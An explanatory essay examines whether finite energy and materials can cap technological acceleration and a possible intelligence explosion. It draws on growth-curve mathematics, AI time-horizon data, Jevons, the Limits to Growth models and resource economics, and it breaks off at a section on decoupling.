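# Whether finite resources can bound technological acceleration, and what this means for runaway AI progress

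## What would it mean for finite resources to bound technological acceleration?

According to the finite-resource argument, technological progress cannot keep accelerating forever because it consumes energy, metals and land, and the Earth has only so much of each. People have long made versions of this argument about population and industry. Some now use it against the forecast that artificial intelligence (AI) systems will take over the research that produces better AI systems, and that AI progress will then keep accelerating. The mathematician I. J. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" in 1965, and "runaway AI progress" means the same thing.

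The argument has three steps:

1. The world is finite.
2. Growth in technology needs resources from that world.
3. Technological acceleration must therefore end.

The argument seems to show that claims of runaway AI progress must be wrong. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026) give a current version of the three steps in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, with energy as the resource. They calculate that demand growing at any steady percentage would exceed every energy source on Earth surprisingly soon, including sunlight and the deuterium in the oceans (a form of hydrogen that could fuel fusion reactors). They discuss AI mainly as a reason for the limits to arrive earlier. Dettmers, in *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, applies physical limits directly to AI forecasts. He argues from "the physical reality of computation" that artificial general intelligence, a system with roughly human ability across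 most intellectual work, will not come.

Few people who forecast an intelligence explosion dispute that the world is finite. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) doubts that anyone in the field expects a real capability to become infinite. He points out that even Ray Kurzweil, the futurist most closely associated with the "technological singularity", thought infinite knowledge was hard to explain "from a finite world". Kurzweil still expected extremely fast growth.

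The dispute is therefore over the last inference, from "acceleration must end" to "AI progress will not run away". A forest fire must go out because its supply of wood is finite, but it can destroy the forest first. The inference holds only if acceleration ends early enough and the limit applies to the process that drives AI progress.

### Ceilings, rate limits and exhausted stocks

A ceiling is the highest level a quantity can reach, however long it takes. Ord lists several candidates for AI, including the best possible silicon chip, the best possible neural network, and the intelligence obtainable from the resources of a single solar system. These candidates are at very different levels, so the claim that a ceiling exists is weak unless it is clear which one is meant.

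A rate limit bounds how fast a quantity can grow, whatever its ceiling. Ord's main example is generation time, the time it takes for one AI system to help build a better one. If generation time cannot fall below some minimum, growth settles into a straight line when each generation adds a fixed amount of capability, and into a steady exponential when each adds a fixed percentage. In both cases growth continues but stops accelerating. Its pace could still be very high. Ord considers a tenfold speed-up, which would fit a decade of human-led progress into each year. A rate limit need not involve a shortage of materials. The French thinker Jacques Ellul, for example, argued that technique, his word for the whole set of methods chosen for efficiency, slows itself.

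Growth can also end because it uses something up. Here it matters whether the resource is a stock, a total amount available such as ore in the ground, or a flow, an amount supplied per year such as refined metal or sunlight. If a stock would last N years at today's rate of use, and use grows at a continuous rate g, the stock runs out after

ln(1 + gN) / g years.

Nachtrieb and Smith think AI could raise the growth of electricity use from 3% to 15% a year. A stock that would last 10,000 years at today's rate of use lasts about 190 years if use grows by 3% a year, and about 49 years if it grows by 15%. At those growth rates, a stock a hundred times larger lasts about 344 and 79 years respectively. This is why Nachtrieb and Smith can say that uncertainty about the remaining coal, oil, gas and uranium makes no difference to their conclusion. The result therefore depends heavily on demand growing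 at the same rate throughout.

A flow such as sunlight, by contrast, limits how much energy people can collect in a year, but they can keep collecting that much for as long as the sun shines. And a factory that makes the same number of chips every year still increases the world's supply of chips, as long as it makes them faster than old ones wear out.

### Three growth curves

Acceleration is a rise in the rate of progress. A quantity accelerates if it grows by 3% one year, 4% the next and 5% the year after, but not if it grows by a steady 3% a year. Here, A is the quantity and t is time.

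**Exponential growth** is growth in proportion to size:

A(t) = A₀e^(kt)

where A₀ is the starting level and k the growth rate. The time needed to double never changes. The quantity passes every finite level eventually but is finite on every date.

**Faster-than-exponential growth** has a doubling time that shrinks. The standard example is the hyperbola:

A(t) = C / (T − t)

where C is a constant and T a fixed date. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes a year, the next takes six months and the next three, so that infinitely many doublings fit into two years. On paper the quantity reaches infinity at T.

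**S-shaped growth** starts out close to exponential and flattens toward a ceiling L. The usual form is the logistic curve:

A(t) = L / (1 + (L/A₀ − 1)e^(−kt))

Only the hyperbola among these formulas reaches infinity in finite time. Other growth can be faster than exponential and still never do so. In Ord's example, A grows in proportion to A × log A, so its doubling time keeps shrinking, but A remains finite on every date. Ord also shows that if improvement arrives in separate rounds, as it does when people train one AI system after another, reaching infinity by a fixed date requires infinitely many rounds before that date. The length of a round would therefore have to shrink quickly toward zero. A minimum length for each round is enough to rule that out, regardless of the size of the Earth.

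In 1960, *Doomsday*, by von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, forecast that world population would follow a hyperbola and approach infinity on Friday 13 November 2026 if it kept growing as it had for two millennia. IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026) reports that the formula came closer than many demographers' projections in the 1970s and 1980s, but that population began to fall behind it around 1993, partly because birth rates declined. It was already clear in 1960 that a finite planet could not hold infinitely many people, but no one could tell from this when the curve would fail, or that people choosing to have fewer children would contribute. The episode is also a warning about extrapolation. The economist Javier Birchenall, quoted in Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht*, says von Foerster's mistake was to treat a passing demographic phase as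 a universal law.

### Why early data do not reveal the ceiling

A quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every year while it is small could keep growing exponentially, or it could follow a logistic curve that levels off at 1,000 or at one million.

| Year | No ceiling | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 31 | 32 |
| 8 | 256 | 204 | 256 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 1,023 |
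| 15 | 32,768 | 970 | 31,728 |

After five years, the curve with the low ceiling is only about 3% below the pure exponential, a gap that ordinary measurement error would hide. After eight years it is about 20% below, and by year ten, when it reaches its midpoint, the difference is plain. Raising the ceiling a thousand times, or three orders of magnitude, only moves the midpoint from year ten to year twenty.

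*Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) explains that early data reveal a lot about the growth rate but almost nothing about whatever will slow the growth, because the slowing has barely begun. The paper also constructs S-curves that are exactly exponential until halfway to the ceiling, so even an infinite number of perfect measurements from the first half would not reveal where the ceiling is. It uses oil as a cautionary example. The geologist M. King Hubbert predicted in 1956 that world production would peak between 1985 and 2000, and others have predicted an imminent peak ever since. Production kept rising, even though oil is finite and the forecasters had good data. Fitting software can make forecasts worse, because a fitted logistic curve tends to flatten as early and as low as the procedure allows (*Forecasting*, 2020).

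AI researchers have already faced this problem. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, estimates a "time horizon" for each major AI system, which is the length of software task, measured in a skilled person's working time, that the system completes half the time. METR found that time horizons were growing exponentially. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted a logistic curve to METR's figures up to November 2025 and got a midpoint of 6 June 2025, already in the past. They added that the data alone could not rule out either exponential or logistic growth.

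METR kept adding systems to its plot of AI time horizons until Claude Mythos in May 2026. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) re-estimates the horizons and criticises the measure, because a jump from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, but it does not challenge the exponential rise. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that the logistic forecast predicts a slowdown too early, since every exponential eventually becomes an S-curve, but not necessarily when somebody is analysing it.

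I would not go so far as to call the S-curve view refuted, and neither should a careful reader of the plot.

Ge and colleagues' second model multiplies one S-curve for an AI system's basic abilities by another for its trained step-by-step reasoning. It hardly departs from METR's exponential before July 2026, so results from that spring cannot test it. METR's tasks also stop at 16 hours of human work, as Ord notes, which leaves little room on the present scale to see whether the trend bends. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures and attributes it to reasoning models. This finding is equally compatible with a lasting change of pace and with a single boost that will wear off.

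### When one scarce input holds back the rest

Growth that needs a resource does not always need more of it. How much more depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another in production. Let Y be output, R a scarce input and L a second input, such as labour. In AI research the scarce input might be compute, the computing power that people use to train, run and experiment on AI systems, counted in operations. Economists often relate the three with the constant-elasticity production function:

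Y = [aR^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with σ = 1 / (1 − ρ)

The formula raises each input to a power, takes a weighted average, and then undoes the power. The weight a sets the importance of R, and σ is the elasticity of substitution.

Suppose both inputs have equal weight and start at 1, and L then grows a thousandfold while R stays fixed. If σ is 0.5, output rises from 1 to just under 2 and cannot exceed 2 however much L grows. If σ is 1, where the formula becomes a simple product of powers, output rises to about 32, and if σ is 2, it rises to about 266. Output has no ceiling in either of these cases, so a fixed supply of one input caps output only if the elasticity is below 1. Finite resources could still limit output at higher elasticities because L needs resources too, since workers eat and computers draw power. Whether they do depends on how much of the scarce input each extra unit of L uses.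 The formula also assumes the same elasticity at every scale, which becomes more doubtful the further one extrapolates.

### What a proposed limit has to show

Anyone who cites a limit as a reason to doubt runaway AI progress first has to say what it bounds. For example, a shortage of copper could delay new data centres without stopping researchers from finding better algorithms for the chips already installed.

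Whether a limit matters also depends on how far away it is. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of objections to the idea that AI could cause explosive economic growth, accepts that physical limits will stop growth at some point but rates them "very unlikely" to block explosive growth this century, because the economy is so far below them. A commenter on the LessWrong post *All exponentials are eventually s curves* asks forecasters to estimate the curve's midpoint and maximum, with error bars, or to say outright that both are too far away to matter for their purpose.

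Finally, new supply, a substitute or a more efficient process can each raise a ceiling or make a stock last longer, and AI might help with all three. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) argues that, in the extreme case of an AI far more capable than any person, constraints on growth would probably loosen right after its arrival, because very advanced technology could replace most scarce materials, though this would take energy. But if growth then sped up substantially, it could soon use up the gain.

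## Why might resource exhaustion end technological growth?

A shortage can slow technology long before a resource runs out. Workers and machines used to extract fuel and metal are not available to build factories or do research. If extraction takes more and more of them, growth can stop while plenty is left in the ground. The strongest versions of the resource argument, starting with a Victorian book about coal, rely on this rising demand for workers and machines.

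### Jevons and the cost of deep coal

In *The Coal Question* (1865), the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that Britain could not keep growing as it had since the arrival of steam power, because coal would become more expensive to mine. He called the mines "literally inexhaustible" because miners would never reach the bottom, but they would have to dig deeper, and the cost of a shaft rose much faster than its depth. Mine owners also risked their money long before they sold any coal. The Monkwearmouth pit, for example, took twenty years to complete. Jevons thought manufacturers would pay twice as much for fuel if British coal came from an average depth of about 2,000 feet.

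British coal production had grown by 3% to 4% a year since official records began in 1854. The geologist Edward Hull had estimated that Britain had 83,000 million tons of coal within 4,000 feet of the surface, though the deepest mine of the time went down only 2,500 feet. At the 1861 rate of 83.6 million tons a year, that coal would have lasted almost 1,000 years. If production instead grew by 3.5% a year, the rate Jevons used, it would reach about 2,600 million tons in 1961 and total roughly 100,000 million tons over 110 years, more than Hull's estimate of the supply.

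Jevons thought Britain could not burn all this coal, so the growth of its coal use would have to slow noticeably within a century. The Victorian Web quotes the caption of the graph opposite his title page, which describes the curve as "showing the impossibility of a long continuance of that progress". Royal Commissions appointed in 1866 and 1901 nevertheless treated his figures as a forecast, and discredited the argument because actual consumption differed.

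Jevons's conclusion was also narrower than the modern argument. It concerned Britain's industrial lead, which he expected to pass to Pennsylvania as British fuel became more expensive. He thought importing coal would not help, because coal is so bulky that factories would move to the mines. He saw no limit to British skill and energy, only to "our gross material resources". His argument therefore depended on coal having no good substitute, and on more efficient engines raising total coal use instead of lowering it, an effect now known as the Jevons paradox.

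### How growth shortens the life of a stock

Jevons's calculation is an early case of the exhaustion formula, ln(1 + gN) / g, which comes from adding up each year's use. If people use R units of a resource this year and use grows at a continuous rate g, total use after T years is

R(e^(gT) − 1) / g.

If R is the amount used per year today, a stock that would last N years at that rate contains RN units. The formula gives the time T at which total use reaches RN.

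If use of a resource grows 3% a year, a stock that would last 100 years at present use lasts about 46, and a stock ten times larger lasts about 114. If Britain had 50% more coal than Hull estimated, the formula for exponential growth gives about 11 extra years of coal, whereas Jevons guessed that the climax of Britain's growth would come perhaps a generation later.

Meadows, Meadows and colleagues (1972), in *The Limits to Growth*, applied the formula to nineteen minerals and fuels. They were a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and they wrote the book for the Club of Rome, an informal association of scientists, industrialists and officials. These are some of their figures, in years from 1970:

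| Resource | Yearly growth in use | Lifetime at constant use | Lifetime with growth | Lifetime with growth and five times the reserves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aluminium | 6.4% | 100 | 31 | 55 |
| Chromium | 2.6% | 420 | 95 | 154 |
| Coal | 4.1% | 2,300 | 111 | 150 |
| Copper | 4.6% | 36 | 21 | 48 |
| Petroleum | 3.9% | 31 | 20 | 50 |

Even with five times the known reserves, copper would have run out around 2018 if demand had grown by 4.6% a year. Mines still produce it, so reserves grew more than fivefold, demand grew more slowly, or both. Known reserves are only the deposits that people have found and can mine at a profit, a small and changeable part of what the Earth contains. Meadows and colleagues did not treat these lifetimes as forecasts, because real availability also depended on ore quality, mining technology, prices and substitutes.

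The formula describes growing use of a resource, but technology can grow without using more of it each year. If people used 1% less of a resource each year, all their future use would add up to 100 years' worth at today's rate, so a 100-year stock would never quite run out. Economists have argued that substitution and invention can cause such a decline.

### Can people recycle their way out?

Recycling makes a stock last longer. If people recovered 90% of a metal after each use and reused it at once, they would need only a tenth as much new ore. That has the same effect as a stock ten times larger, so at 3% growth the stock would last 114 years instead of 46. Even perfect recycling could not meet growing demand forever. Meadows and colleagues calculated that if people had recycled all chromium from 1970 onward, demand would still have exceeded supply after 235 years, because a single year's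 demand would by then be larger than the entire stock.

In *The Entropy Law and the Economic Process* (1971), the economist Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen argued that perfect recycling was impossible for a more basic reason, the second law of thermodynamics. The law states that entropy, roughly a measure of how far energy and matter have spread out, never decreases in an isolated system. Burning coal, for example, destroys no energy, but it turns concentrated energy into lukewarm heat that can do little useful work.

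Georgescu-Roegen compared this to an hourglass. San Diego State University's *Economics & Entropy* explains that no sand enters or leaves the glass, so the amount inside stays the same, but the sand runs only downward and nobody can turn the glass over. He wrote that if S is the Earth's stock of low-entropy resources and r is the average amount people deplete each year, the stock can last at most S/r years. This result is bleaker than Jevons's because even an economy that stopped growing would run down its stock, only later.

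Critics answered that people would learn to recycle their waste, as nature does. Georgescu-Roegen replied that matter degrades as well as energy ("Matter matters, too"), according to Altronovecento's *Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen*. Tyres and coins, for example, wear away into particles that nobody can gather. Iglesias (2013) takes the book's message to be that a slow environmental degradation underlies every market exchange and that recycling cannot reverse it.

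The physical objection is that the second law forbids a fall in entropy only in an isolated system. The Earth receives sunlight and radiates heat into space, so people can use energy from outside to concentrate scattered matter again. For an ideal mixture, the least work needed to extract one mole of a substance (a fixed number of atoms or molecules) is

W = R₀T ln(1/x),

where R₀ is the gas constant, T the absolute temperature and x the substance's share of the mixture. At room temperature, a kilogram of copper scattered at one atom per million would take at least 0.15 kilowatt-hours to recover. Because of the logarithm, making it a thousand times more dilute adds only half as much again to this minimum.

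I think the objection defeats the claim as a law of nature, but much of the claim still holds as one about cost. No real process comes close to the theoretical minimum, because people have to collect, move and treat everything that the copper is mixed with. The last fraction of a material is usually the most expensive to recover or remove. In an example from Meadows and colleagues, removing all organic waste from a sugar factory's water cost 100 times as much as removing 30% of it. Recycling also needs a steady flow of energy, and waste heat puts a physical limit on very large energy use.

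### Poorer ores and poorer fuels

Mining has the same difficulty. Miners generally work the richest and most accessible deposits first, so the grade of the ore (the share of it that is metal) tends to fall as mining continues. Ignoring losses, a ton of metal takes 50 tons of ore at a grade of 2%, 100 tons at 1% and 200 tons at 0.5%. Halving the grade doubles the rock that miners must dig, crush and dispose of, but barely changes the theoretical minimum work.

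Some experts in the early 1970s expected abundant nuclear energy to make even common rock worth mining. The geologist Thomas Lovering, whom Meadows and colleagues quote, disagreed. Mining ordinary granite would leave at least 2,000 tons of waste for every ton of metal. He argued that most of the cost was capital and labour, which cheap energy would not reduce much. Miners would have to shatter the rock with explosives, drill wells, flood the rock with chemicals and keep those chemicals out of the groundwater.

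Better technology can offset falling ore grades for a long time. Meadows and colleagues simulated the future of a resource with chromium's reserves. At first the price stayed low and constant, because mining methods improved as fast as the ore got worse. Later the improvements could not keep up, and the price rose slowly and then very quickly, while users economised and switched to other metals. Mining practically stopped after 125 years, with about 5% of the original supply still in the ground. Doubling the reserves delayed this by only 20 years. The early low price in this simulation did not mean the resource would stay cheap, although people often take low prices as evidence against scarcity.

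Fuels have an additional problem, because people spend energy to obtain energy. Energy return on energy invested (EROI) is the energy that a source delivers divided by the energy people use to get it. The share left for everything else is

1 − 1/EROI.

If the ratio of energy produced to energy used in producing it is 50, people keep 98% of the energy. They keep 90% at a ratio of 10, 80% at 5, 50% at 2, and nothing at 1. An oil field with a ratio of 1 is useless as a source of energy, however much oil it contains. A fall from 50 to 10 would hardly matter, but a fall from 5 to 2 would be severe, so the usual argument is incomplete if it shows only that the ratio is falling.

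Poor ores and poor fuel deposits can also make each other harder to extract. Lower ore grades raise the energy needed for each ton of metal, and deeper or more difficult wells raise the metal needed for each unit of energy. But no physical law requires either amount to rise continuously. Better machines can lower both, and sunlight does not weaken as people collect more of it, although they may use up the best sites for collecting it.

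### How World3 links the limits together

Meadows and colleagues built a computer model called World3 to see how such rising costs would interact with everything else. It combines about a hundred causal relationships, with one world population, one general non-renewable resource and one class of long-lived pollutants. The main links are as follows:

1. Population grows when births exceed deaths, and industrial capital (factories and machines) grows when investment exceeds wear. Left alone, both grow exponentially.
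2. Factories supply tractors, fertiliser and irrigation, which together with land determine how much food people produce. Less food per person raises the death rate.
3. Factories also supply hospitals and schools. These lower the death rate and make birth control more effective. As people get richer they want fewer children, but the change may take a generation or two.
4. Each unit of industrial output uses up some of the resource. As the stock shrinks, extraction takes more capital.
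5. Farms and factories release pollution, which later shortens lives and reduces harvests.

The standard run assumes that people change nothing important and that resources in 1970 would last 250 years at constant use. Industry grows until it needs an enormous supply of resources. As mines become poorer, extraction takes more capital and leaves less for new investment. Eventually investment is too low to replace the machines that wear out, so industrial capital shrinks. Farms and hospitals depend on industry, so food production and health services fall with it. Population keeps rising for a while, then falls.

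Population and industry overshoot the limit because they react to it late. A population can keep growing for up to 70 years after families shrink to replacement size, because many young people have yet to have children. Pollution has similar delays. In a separate simulation of the pesticide DDT, use began to fall in 1970 and reached zero in 2000, but the amount in fish kept rising for more than ten years after 1970 and didn't return to its 1970 level until 1995.

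A delayed response to a resource limit is more dangerous when growth is faster. If a quantity grows at rate r and people respond D years after it passes a limit, it will have reached e^(rD) times the limit. With a delay of 20 years, that factor is about 1.8 at 3% growth and about 20 at 15%. Even a nearby limit may therefore not slow growth in time to prevent a large overshoot.

Meadows and colleagues then tried to remove the limits one at a time:

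| Assumptions | What happened |
|---|---|
| No major change (the standard run) | Resource depletion ended growth |
| Twice the resources | Pollution ended growth |
| Twice the resources, and recycling that cuts new resource use per unit of output to a quarter | Pollution ended growth |
| Also a quarter of the pollution per unit of output | Food ran short when farmers ran out of new land |
| Also twice the yield from farmland | Pollution ended growth, because industry grew so much |
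| Perfect birth control instead of higher yields | Food ran short about 20 years later |
| Both higher yields and perfect birth control | Soil erosion, resource depletion and pollution ended growth together |
| Population held constant from 1975 and capital from 1990, with large savings in resources and pollution | Both levelled off without collapse |

In the last run, average income settled at about half the American level of the time, or three times the world average. In a related pair of runs, when such policies were delayed from 1975 to 2000, the simulated world used about as many resources in those 25 years as it used in 125 years with the earlier start.

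These results are the best argument against the hope that one invention will remove the problem, but they depend on how the team represented invention. World3 has no general variable for technology, and most of the improvements in these runs are single steps, such as a fourfold cut in pollution. Output growing at 3% a year would cancel a fourfold saving in about 46 years. Savings that continued year after year could have a very different effect, and the runs do not model invention that speeds up as the economy grows. So World3 shows how growth could end if technology fails to keep pace with it, but not whether technology would keep pace.

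Meadows and colleagues wrote that none of World3's scenarios was a prediction, and they left the vertical scales off the graphs to emphasise the general pattern. They did claim that growth would stop within a century if the system did not change in any major way. The graphs are easy to misread as dated forecasts because the computer has to assign events to years. EncycloReader describes a run in which industrial output and food per person both peak in 2015, and pollution in 2035. Donella Meadows, one of the book's authors, later expressed "great confidence" in the basic conclusion that the system was unstable, a claim about its behaviour rather than those dates.

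### What later data show

*Recalibration of limits to growth* (Nebel, 2023) reviews two studies in which Graham Turner compared the scenarios with what had happened since. The first, in 2008, used 30 years of data and found that the standard run fitted best. Turner reached the same result in 2012 with 40 years of data, and linked the collapse in the model to the debate about peak oil.

*Update to limits to growth* (Herrington, 2021) compared data with four scenarios from a 2005 version of World3, each with different assumptions about technology, resources and social priorities. The Club of Rome's *Data check on the world model that forecast global collapse* (2021) lists the model's main variables, including population, births, deaths, food, industrial output, services, resources and pollution. Nebel notes that the newer version also has measures of human welfare and ecological footprint.

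Two scenarios fitted the data most closely. In both, growth stops within about a decade and then turns into decline. One ends in a collapse caused by pollution, including greenhouse gases, while the other assumes unusually rapid technological progress and avoids collapse. The scenario with the smallest declines fitted worst, but Herrington found that the differences between scenarios were rarely large and sometimes insignificant. A 2022 follow-up reached much the same conclusions, according to the UC Davis Road Ecology Center's *Limits to Growth model still prescient 50 years later*, which also identifies Herrington as a member of the Club of Rome.

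Nebel instead adjusted the model's parameters so that its output matched the data better. The adjusted model still overshot and collapsed, although most of its peaks were higher and came a few years later. *Limits to Growth Update*, from the newsletter netzero2050, also reports an evaluation that found the 1972 analysis right in direction but too early and too abrupt. This report is second-hand and adds little support.

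A good fit before the turning point is weak evidence of what comes after it. The scenarios resemble one another while growth continues, just as S-curves with different ceilings can look alike early on. Herrington also compared only versions of World3, all four of which limit growth, so the comparison could not test whether a model without those limits would have fitted equally well. Recalibration has a similar weakness, since a model with many adjustable parameters can match past data even if some of its assumed causes are wrong.

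The comparisons weaken the common use of the book as evidence that the world is running out of materials. Turner found the best match with the scenario in which resource depletion ends growth. Herrington found two close matches, and only one of them collapses, because of pollution. The claim about materials therefore relies on Turner's older result. Data from the early 2030s should be more informative, because growth would have stopped by then in both of Herrington's closest scenarios.

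## Can substitution and invention overcome scarcity?

Economists criticised the world models almost as soon as they appeared. "Measurement without Data" (1973), by William Nordhaus of Yale University, is the best-known critique. It reviewed *World Dynamics*, in which the engineer Jay Forrester had described the forerunner of World3. Nordhaus repeated his main objections in an interview with Oltmans (1974), in *On Growth*. In Forrester's model, population grew faster as people got richer, although almost every study had found the opposite. The model left out invention, although output per unit of input had risen by 1.5% to 3% a year for a century. Prices in the model didn't rise as resources ran out, and firms didn't economise, recycle or switch to other materials.

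The objection about population applies less well to World3, where richer people eventually want fewer children. Forrester also defended his own model in *The debate on World dynamics* (Forrester, Low and Mass, 1974). The objection that invention is missing is more damaging. *Lethal Model 2* (Nordhaus, 1992) found that the Limits to Growth team's 1992 update still had no continuing technological change. Nordhaus reproduced the model's projected decline in a few lines of algebra, and reversed it by letting technology improve every year.

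### Living on a shrinking stock

In 1974 the *Review of Economic Studies* published papers by Robert Solow, by Joseph Stiglitz, and by Partha Dasgupta and Geoffrey Heal on whether an economy could maintain its living standards forever while using up a fixed stock of a resource such as oil. Stiglitz named three forces that might make up for the loss: technical change, the substitution of machines and other capital for resources, and returns to scale, where producing on a larger scale yields more output per unit of input.

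The answer depends mainly on the elasticity of substitution, σ, between the resource and capital. Suppose that labour is constant and nobody invents anything. With capital, K, in place of labour, and R as the amount of the resource people use each year, the constant-elasticity production function is

Y = [aR^ρ + (1 − a)K^ρ]^(1/ρ).

**If σ is above 1**, the resource adds to output while it lasts, but the economy can continue without it because capital can produce output by itself. When R is zero, output is still (1 − a)^(1/ρ) × K, which is a quarter of K with equal weights and an elasticity of 2.

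**If σ is below 1**, the resource caps output at a^(1/ρ) × R, however much capital people build. With equal weights and an elasticity of 0.5, the cap is 2R. A stock of 100 units could then yield at most 200 units of output in total, however slowly people used it, so output would have to fall toward zero over time.

Even when other inputs are poor substitutes for a finite resource, invention can sustain the economy if each unit of the resource keeps producing more output. People can then reduce their use at the same rate without losing output. If the stock would run out in 50 years at the current rate of use, output per unit would have to rise by 2% a year forever to prevent that.

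**If σ is exactly 1**, the production function becomes what economists call a Cobb–Douglas function:

Y = K^α R^β

In a competitive market, α and β are the shares of income that go to the owners of capital and of the resource. Production always needs some of the resource, but a tiny amount is enough if there is a very large amount of capital. Solow showed that constant consumption is possible when α is larger than β. The reasoning goes like this:

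1. People keep output constant and invest the same amount each year, so capital grows in a straight line.
2. As capital grows, the resource needed for the same output falls in proportion to K^(−α/β).
3. If α is larger than β, this need falls fast enough for all future use to add up to a finite amount.

Suppose α is 0.2 and β is 0.1. Doubling the capital stock cuts the amount of the resource needed to a quarter, and tripling it cuts the amount to a ninth. If people add as much capital every 25 years as they have today, their total future use of the resource equals only 25 years of use at the present rate. If α equals β, doubling capital only halves the amount needed. Total use then keeps growing, though more and more slowly, and eventually exceeds any finite stock.

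Solow's result holds only if the population is constant and capital never wears out. If a fixed percentage of machines wore out each year, constant investment would eventually only replace them, so capital would stop growing and the economy would need invention to survive. Dasgupta and Heal found that if people give less weight to later generations simply because they live later, the plan they consider best can let consumption fall toward zero, even when they could have kept it constant.

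### How easily can people replace resources?

Stiglitz looked for evidence on the elasticity in a chapter of *Scarcity and Growth Reconsidered*, edited by Smith (1979). If it were far below 1, a resource that became scarce should take a rapidly rising share of national income, because users would have to keep buying it at almost any price. He saw few dramatic shifts of this kind over the previous century. Land's share had even fallen, from as much as half of national income in earlier times, although there were far more people per acre. Substitution also happens outside factories, because customers can buy different products even if no manufacturer can use less of a metal.

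The long-run outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution when hardly any of the resource is left. All the data come from times when people had plenty of it, and replacing the first half of the world's oil may be much easier than replacing the last tenth. Stiglitz accepted that the elasticity might fall as resources became scarcer. He suspected that a statistical test would be too imprecise to settle the argument between optimists and pessimists.

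Stiglitz also set aside the laws of thermodynamics and the very long run. Georgescu-Roegen, who had argued that even recycling must run down the Earth's resources, objected in Smith's volume that the problem concerned "the entire future". His objection holds against anyone who promises endless growth. But forecasts of runaway AI progress usually cover decades, and over that period Stiglitz's questions about substitutes and invention matter far more.

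How much invention would be enough? Nordhaus assumed an elasticity of 1, population growth of 1% a year and a resource stock that people deplete by 0.5% a year. He gave land and resources together a 20% share of income, half of it for resources. Living standards then rise if output per unit of input improves by more than

(0.2 × 1%) + (0.1 × 0.5%) = 0.25% a year.

The first term is the loss from spreading fixed land and limited resources over more people, and the second is the loss from depletion. Even if people used up 3% of the remaining stock each year, the required rate would be only 0.5% a year, below the 1% to 2% that rich countries had historically achieved.

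If the elasticity is below 1, the small share of resources in that sum is misleading, because the share would rise toward 100% as resources ran out. If invention did not help, the whole economy would eventually shrink as fast as its resource use. Nordhaus therefore thought economists would go too far if they called the pessimistic outcome impossible. He wrote that "a price system can signal absolute scarcity but cannot prevent it".

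His figures for American mining show that invention overcame scarcity in copper but not in oil and gas. Between 1973 and 1989, output per hour of work grew by 6% a year in copper mining but fell by 3.5% a year in oil and gas. At those rates, a copper miner's hourly output more than doubled in 16 years, while an oil and gas worker's fell by over 40%.

The reply is also weaker for pollution than for mining. Coal and copper have owners who can charge more when supplies shrink, but nobody owns the atmosphere. If a pollutant becomes catastrophic above some level and emissions per unit of output cannot fall, the rate at which nature removes the pollutant limits output. Only an invention that cuts emissions would help. Nordhaus gave an illustration in which a doubling of carbon dioxide would be catastrophic, and world output could have risen only slightly above its 1992 level. He stressed that nobody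 had shown these assumptions to be realistic.

### Why ideas are different from materials

Paul Romer built his theory of economic growth in *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990) on the fact that ideas are "non-rival", meaning that one person's use of an idea leaves no less of it for anyone else. Two factories can use the same furnace design, for example, but they can't burn the same ton of coal. To double its production, a company needs twice as many machines, workers and materials, but it can reuse the same designs. If the designs also improve, production more than doubles.

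This makes invention unusually powerful against scarcity. Someone who finds a way to make electric motors with 10% less copper pays for the research once, and every manufacturer can then save copper on every motor. The same research is worth more in a larger economy, whereas a copper deposit must be split among more customers.

Ideas can also make a product more valuable without adding material to it. People may pay more for a better medicine or computer program, for example. But using these products still requires something physical. A program occupies a chip and uses electricity whenever it runs, and copying the program doesn't supply another chip to run it on.

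Economic value could therefore grow forever on a fixed supply of energy only if the value people got from each unit grew without limit. The physicist Tom Murphy has objected that energy would then become extremely cheap compared with income. For example, an economy that grew by 2% a year for 500 years would become about 20,000 times larger. If energy use and energy prices stayed the same, energy spending that began at 8% of income would fall to 0.0004%. A few rich people could then afford to buy the whole supply, and their bids would drive the price back up. This seems a good reason to doubt that value could grow for many centuries without growth in energy use, but it is a weak reason to doubt such growth over 20 or 30 years.

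### The bet between Simon and Ehrlich

In 1980 the economist Julian Simon offered to bet that raw materials would become cheaper. The biologist Paul Ehrlich, who had warned of mass famine in *The Population Bomb*, accepted with two colleagues, John Harte and John Holdren. They chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, and imagined buying $200 worth of each. If the inflation-adjusted price of the $1,000 basket was higher ten years later, Simon would pay them the difference, and if it was lower, they would pay him.

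World population grew by about 800 million over the decade, but the basket lost more than half its value. In October 1990 Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07.

The starting date helped Simon a great deal. Metals were expensive in 1980 after the price rises of the 1970s, and the tin price collapsed in 1985 when an international agreement to support it broke down. *Luck or Skill?* (Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski, 2010) repeated the bet for other ten-year periods since 1900 and found that Ehrlich would have won roughly 60% of them.

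That doesn't vindicate Ehrlich's forecasts of famine or show that metals were running out. Price is an indirect measure of scarcity. Stiglitz explained in Smith's volume that the owner of a deposit can sell now and earn interest on the money, or wait. In a competitive market, waiting pays equally well only if the price minus the cost of extraction rises at the rate of interest. But if better machines cut the cost of extraction quickly, the price can fall for years while the deposits become more valuable. Over ten years, prices mostly reflect booms, recessions and changes in mining.

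### Has growth separated from energy and materials?

Economists say that growth has decoupled from a resource when output grows faster than use of the resource. The decoupling is relative if use still rises and absolute if use falls. Relative decoupling makes a stock last longer, while absolute decoupling could make it last indefinitely, but only if use kept falling fast enough.

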